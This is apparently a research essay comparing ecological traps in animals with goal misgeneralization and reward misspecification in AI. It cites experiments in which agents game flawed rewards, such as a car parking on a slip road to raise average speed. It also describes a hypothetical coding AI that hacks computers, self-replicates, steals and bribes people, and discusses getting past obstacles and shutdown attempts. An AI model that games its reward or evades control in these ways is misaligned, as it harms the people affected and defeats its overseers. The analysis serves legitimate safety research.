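As a rule of thumb in population genetics, chance largely decides the fate of a gene whose relative advantage is well below 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. For 10,000 breeding mayflies, 1/(2N) is 0.00005. Suppose that some natural surface once fooled one female in 100,000 and that she lost all her eggs. A gene for avoiding this mistake would have had a relative advantage of only 0.00001, too small for selection to favour it reliably. If roads later fool half the females, females following the same egg-laying rule lose half their eggs on average.

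The theorem is only an analogy here and proves nothing about mayflies. Its ε is fixed, whereas the difference that selection can act on varies with population size and the mutations that arise. The mutations were important in the spider mites, where selection was strong but evidently had no suitable variants to act on. The theorem also covers every possible policy, while selection can act only on variants that exist.

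A deeper difference is what the system can perceive. In its basic form, the theorem assumes that the agent can tell which situation it is in, so some policy performs perfectly in every situation and the proxy-seeker does slightly worse. An animal often can't tell, so a rule that makes it flee from 27 percent of harmless things may be the best its senses allow. If so, even unlimited selection would keep that rule as long as the animal's senses stayed the same.

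### Could search still change the odds?

These models support the occurrence thesis because each produces a harmful response to a misleading cue without any search. But leaving something out of a model doesn't show that it has no effect, and there are reasons to think that a system's internal processes affect how likely it is to fail.

*Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) compares three populations that behave identically on average before a change and differently after it. In its example, animals compete for food worth 1 unit, and a fight does 2 units of harm. At the stable outcome, half of all choices are aggressive, and each animal gains an average of 0.25 units per contest. This could happen because half the animals are always aggressive, because each animal chooses at random every time, or because each adjusts its aggression to the value of the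 food.

If the food's value falls to 0.5, the always-aggressive animals lose 0.125 per contest and the peaceful ones gain 0.125. The animals that choose at random average zero, while those that adjust still gain 0.1875. But if the food becomes more valuable, the animals that adjust do worse than the others because they all fight more, so the more flexible mechanism isn't always the safer one. None of these animals needs to plan. The example also shows that past behaviour alone isn't enough to predict the effect of a change.

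Search could have a similarly mixed effect. Mortier and Bonte note that an animal that accurately assessed how well it would do in each habitat would by definition avoid this kind of trap. But a planner that compared habitats by a misleading cue would still choose the wrong one.

Elliott and colleagues' formula also suggests that training might abandon the proxy sooner if the network already contains a planner that can aim at any square, because changing the planner's target from the corner to the cheese might add little complexity. But the corner might equally be the simpler target for a planner, in which case the proxy could last just as long. Researchers could test this by training agents with and without search on the same mixtures of mazes and comparing how many distinguishing mazes each kind needs before it goes for the cheese.

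## Does stronger optimization make the failure worse?

The severity thesis is that optimization strength determines how harmful the failure is. It generalizes the intuition that a clever system with the wrong goal is more dangerous than a stupid one. People mean several things by "strength" and at least two things by "harm", and the evidence is much better for some combinations of these meanings than for others.

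### Strength and harm

Optimization can be strong in three senses. A training process is strong if it runs for a long time, tries many candidates and reliably keeps the ones that score best. Internal search is strong if the system considers many plans, looks far ahead and judges them accurately. General competence is strong if the system reliably gets results in different situations, by whatever means. A system can have one of these strengths without the others.

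| System | Training or selection | Internal search | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfly | Many generations | None known | Narrow |
| Hand-written route planner | None | Thorough | High, but only for routes |
| AlphaGo's policy network | Extensive | No built-in look-ahead | High, but only at Go |

Harm can mean either a loss on the training objective (such as missed reward or, for an animal, lost offspring) or damage to everything else. A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road loses all her offspring but does almost no damage to anything around her. People who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals are mostly worried about damage to others, and the mayfly case provides little evidence about that.

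### What animals lose without planning

A female mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road loses every one, so a mayfly that used planning to reach the same road would do no worse. The failure can therefore be as bad as possible without any internal search, at least when measured by loss on the training objective.

Traps can also harm whole populations. Young African penguins leave their colonies and swim to cool, plankton-rich water, which used to contain plenty of sardines and anchovies. Fishing and climate change have made these fish scarce in some areas, but the plankton is still there. In *Metapopulation Tracking Juvenile Penguins Reveals an Ecosystem-wide Ecological Trap*, Sherley, Ludynia and colleagues (2017) tracked 54 juveniles from eight colonies by satellite. The birds swam almost four times as fast as the currents, so they were not just drifting, and many ended up where there was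 little to eat.

The researchers then modelled the population in South Africa's Western Cape. The model predicted 2,531 breeding pairs in 2015 using the juvenile survival rate observed after 2001 (19 percent), and 5,026 using the rate from before 2001 (50 percent). This comparison attributes the whole fall in juvenile survival to the trap, which may overstate the trap's effect. The modelled population shrank in both cases, by about 21 percent a year with the trap and 16 percent without it.

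Sherley and colleagues suggest that the penguins may be following the smell of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that forms where tiny animals graze on plankton. They did not confirm this or test whether the birds plan, so the penguins are better evidence of how much harm a trap can do than of what causes it.

Strawberry hermit crabs die in plastic containers that wash up on remote islands. *Entrapment in plastic debris endangers hermit crabs* (Lavers et al., 2019) estimates that debris traps and kills about 508,000 crabs on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands and 61,000 on Henderson Island. The abstract gives these as yearly deaths, but according to the blog Sciency Thoughts (2019), Lavers and colleagues warn in the paper itself against reading them as annual rates, since some of the shells may have been in the containers for more than a year. The Cocos figure is an extrapolation from 218 bottles, 190 of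 which were empty. Nobody knows how many crabs live on the islands, so the effect on the population is unclear.

Each crab's death can lead to more, which is more relevant here than the total number of deaths. Hermit crabs live in shells left by other animals, and good shells are scarce. As Lavers's co-author Alex Bond explains in Davis, *Over 600,000 hermit crabs die in plastic bottles on two remote islands*, a dying crab gives off a scent that signals to others that a shell is available. More crabs climb in, can't get out, and add to the scent. One container held 526 crabs.

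A misleading cue can cause increasing harm, including to other animals, even if no animal gets better at pursuing it. Much of the harm occurs because the container is too slippery to climb. In *Marine-dumped waste tyres cause the ghost fishing of hermit crabs*, Sogabe and Takatsuji (2021) report a similar problem under water. They counted 1,278 hermit crabs in six sunken tyres over a year, and an aquarium test confirmed that crabs could not get out of a tyre.

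Other traps are much milder. Red-backed shrikes in Belgium prefer to nest in clearings in spruce plantations, where males settle on average more than three days earlier than on farmland. But pairs on farmland raised more young, and in better condition (Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues, 2011, *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape*). A clearing is only a worse place to nest, so a shrike that chooses one loses some of its offspring, while a road kills every egg a mayfly lays on it. This difference has no obvious connection to how well either animal thinks.

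Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled linked populations and found that the worst traps took up a large share of the habitat, greatly reduced fitness and were highly attractive. The first two properties depend mostly on the environment, while attractiveness depends partly on the animal. An animal that pursues a cue more reliably will fall for the trap more often, and this kind of competence doesn't require planning.

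### Two agents that did harm by becoming skilled

Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees on a small grid. The trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left, so the best policy was to stop chopping when trees became scarce. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, and the grid usually had ten. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, until it had cleared every tree in most copies of the grid. After that, it earned almost nothing for a long time.

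While it was clumsy, the agent had always done better by chopping faster, so it had not yet learned to hold back. Greater competence turned a harmless tendency into a destructive one. This supports the severity thesis, with two reservations. First, the agent never stopped learning and eventually learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained, so more training worsened the harm and then corrected it. (In a version where trees could not grow back from nothing, the agent still cut down the last one, and there was no recovery.) Second, an agent that could foresee how slowly the trees would return would have had a reason to stop earlier, so planning might well have made this failure less severe.

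The agent that followed a misleading partner through coloured spheres is a clearer case. Shah and colleagues found that it scored far below a policy that moved at random. An agent that wandered or did nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1, because it would seldom have reached a sphere. The trained agent scored lower because it was skilled enough to reach one wrong sphere after another, and it lost points for each.

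In this game, an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal did worse than an incompetent one. The researchers did not check whether the agent planned its route, so the result is evidence about competence rather than search.

### Five obstacles

A simple calculation shows when competence matters. Suppose that a system is heading for a harmful target with *n* obstacles in the way, and gets past each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching the target is

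pⁿ

Let a reflex get past each obstacle half the time and a planner 95 percent of the time.

| Obstacles | Reflex reaches the target | Planner reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

With five obstacles, the planner is about 25 times as likely as the non-planner to reach the target, but with none, they do equally well. The mayfly's situation is close to the no-obstacle case. Nothing stands between her and the asphalt, so a planner with the same goal would have no advantage over her.

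Most of the AI harms people fear belong further down the table, because large-scale damage usually requires getting past locks, passwords, suspicious people and attempts to switch the system off. Evan Hubinger made a similar argument in reply to Barnett's lander example. He agreed that the systems in simple examples can stay capable while pursuing the wrong thing, but thought that a system needs optimization to get capabilities "robust enough to pose a serious risk". He was "pretty uncertain" about this.

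Shah and colleagues, for example, imagine a company that trains an AI to write software. The AI learns the goal of getting people to click the button that accepts its code. This goal is harmless as long as writing useful code is the best way to get clicks. Once the AI can make wider plans, it hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. The researchers consider the story quite implausible as written. But a reflex with the same goal could not take most of these steps, because each is useful only as preparation for a later one.

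The table also complicates the severity thesis, because the formula contains only *p*, the chance of getting past an obstacle. A reflex that succeeded 95 percent of the time would be exactly as dangerous as the planner. Having many systems can also make up for low skill. If 100 reflexive systems each try the five obstacles independently, the chance that at least one gets through all five is about 96 percent.

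### Can heuristics be that good?

Barnett thought that they could, but the switch-case agents that were supposed to show this could call on subroutines that search.

One reader objected that a big enough lookup table could do anything in principle but would probably lose to an agent that searches. The reader argued that humans would not have needed to evolve the ability to search over possible actions if bundles of heuristics worked just as well in the same complicated environments.

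This is a reasonable argument that search is useful, but it doesn't show that search is necessary for serious harm. Disease-causing bacteria kill a great many people without planning anything. Their ways of getting past the body's defences come from selection among countless variants over many generations, so the strong optimization that made them dangerous took place outside the bacterium.

Heuristics probably work best against obstacles that resemble the ones that shaped them. AlphaGo's policy network plays Go very well, but it would be useless for getting through a locked door. A planner with a good model of the world can sometimes deal with an obstacle that neither it nor its ancestors have met. Search should therefore matter most when obstacles are both numerous and unfamiliar. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by giving agents with and without search the same wrong goal and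 comparing the damage.

### Over-optimizing the wrong objective

The best-known results on optimization and harm concern *reward misspecification*, a different failure in which developers reward the wrong thing, as the Hanoi government did when it paid for rats' tails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this can happen together with goal misgeneralization, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly even from that goal.

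*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a robot optimizes an objective that leaves out some of the things people care about. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation website care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four amounts, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so they tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement.

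Suppose that the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Pursuing the proxy helps everyone up to the midpoint. After that, each small gain in revenue and engagement uses resources that did more good elsewhere, and pursuing the proxy to the end leaves the site worse off than when it started.

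The loss here is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Some attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. It must also be impossible to keep utility above a fixed level while any one attribute goes to an extreme. For example, unlimited revenue could not make up for a ruined community.

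The theorem assumes nothing about how the robot works internally. It requires the robot to raise the proxy as far as possible, but not to plan, so a simple rule that kept making small improvements could qualify. A mayfly would not qualify, because she stops when she runs out of eggs. The damage depends on how far a system can change the world to raise its proxy, which is one reason to expect a highly capable system to do more of it.

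Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea on trained agents. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They then varied the agents' "optimization power", meaning the effective range of policies open to an agent. Larger networks, longer training, and more precise observations or actions each increase it.

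In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. The many cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, so average speed went up, but average journey time also went up because the stopped car never finished its journey.

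True performance fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some level of capability. It did not fall in the remaining four cases. For example, one Atari agent earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game, which was the true measure. More optimization is harmful only if a stronger agent can reach situations where the proxy and the true objective diverge.

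These results may not carry over to goal misgeneralization. A learned goal that leaves out something important could do the same kind of damage as a badly written one if a system pursues it hard enough, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics would apply to it equally well. But while longer training on a wrong reward keeps pushing the agent toward the wrong thing, longer training on a correct reward can remove a wrong goal if it includes situations that expose that goal. The tree-chopping agent recovered in this way, and Elliott and colleagues' agent stopped running to the corner and learned to go to the cheese.

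### Do more capable systems fail more coherently?

The severity thesis usually assumes that a capable system will pursue its wrong goal consistently, which matters because consistent errors add up. A robot that takes 100 one-metre steps in the same wrong direction ends up 100 metres away. If it takes each step in a random direction instead, it typically ends up about 10 metres away.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistently language models fail. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

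error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. They called variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is random.

In tests on science questions, programming and safety, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size depended on the task. Within one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

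The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal.

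Greater incoherence in stronger models is evidence against one route from capability to severe harm, but the evidence is limited because incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the total error. Suppose a weak model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a stronger one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.07 is variance. Incoherence rises from 50 to 70 percent even though both bias and variance fall. A random mistake can also be disastrous if nobody can undo it.

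The tasks mostly had clear right answers, and the researchers did not design them to separate a learned proxy from the intended goal. An agent that runs past the coin in level after level would score very low on incoherence, and the experiments don't rule out a much more capable agent that does the same. The models were also from 2025 and considerably weaker than the best ones now.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps. The first, between a model's behaviour and its training objective, includes goal misgeneralization. The second, between that objective and what the developers wanted, includes misspecification. They expect the first gap to shrink as models improve and worry that the second will remain. If they are right, stronger systems might fail less often because of goal misgeneralization and more often because of badly chosen rewards.

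### Learning a way out

Greater capability can also help a system escape a trap. Northern quolls, small Australian marsupials, can die from eating a large cane toad. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* mentions that some survive eating a small one and then avoid large ones too. Some primates learn to disarm snares.

But the paper's main argument is that learning often fails. To learn, an animal has to notice the cue, respond to it, experience the result and connect the two. It can't do this if the first mistake kills it or if it makes the choice only once, as a mayfly does. A frog that lays her eggs in a pond that will dry up may leave before the tadpoles die. Even an animal that sees the bad result may take it for ordinary bad luck if its food supply has always been unreliable.

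Learning can also create traps. Gannets that find discarded fish near fishing boats learn to follow the boats, although this fish is poor food for their chicks. The adults get an easy meal every time, so they have little reason to stop.

Adult African penguins do not seem to fall into the same trap as juveniles. Sherley and colleagues leave open whether the adults have learned where to feed or are simply the birds that never went to the wrong place.

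Red-necked grebes, waterbirds that nest on fish ponds in eastern Poland, provide a more detailed test. Some of these ponds contain year-old carp. In spring, a few of the carp are small enough for the adult birds to eat, so the ponds look attractive. By the time the chicks hatch, the carp are too big for them to eat and have depleted the insects and tadpoles the chicks could have eaten. Ponds with newly hatched carp look poor in spring but are full of food later.

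Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive*, followed marked birds from one year to the next. Pairs that had nested on a bad pond moved in 33 of 40 cases. In 25 of those moves, they went to a pond that had been good the year before, and Kloskowski saw several of the birds visit their future pond in advance.

In 26 of the 33 moves, the new pond was bad. The grebes that moved had noticed their mistake, gathered information and acted on it, but the information was a year out of date. The fish farmers often changed the stock between years, so a pond that had been good one summer could be a trap the next. Of the 40 bad ponds where the birds had started, 21 became good, so 21 pairs would have had a good pond if every pair had stayed, but only 10 ended up with one. The pairs that stayed were too few to show a reliable difference, and those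 that moved did not raise significantly more or fewer young.
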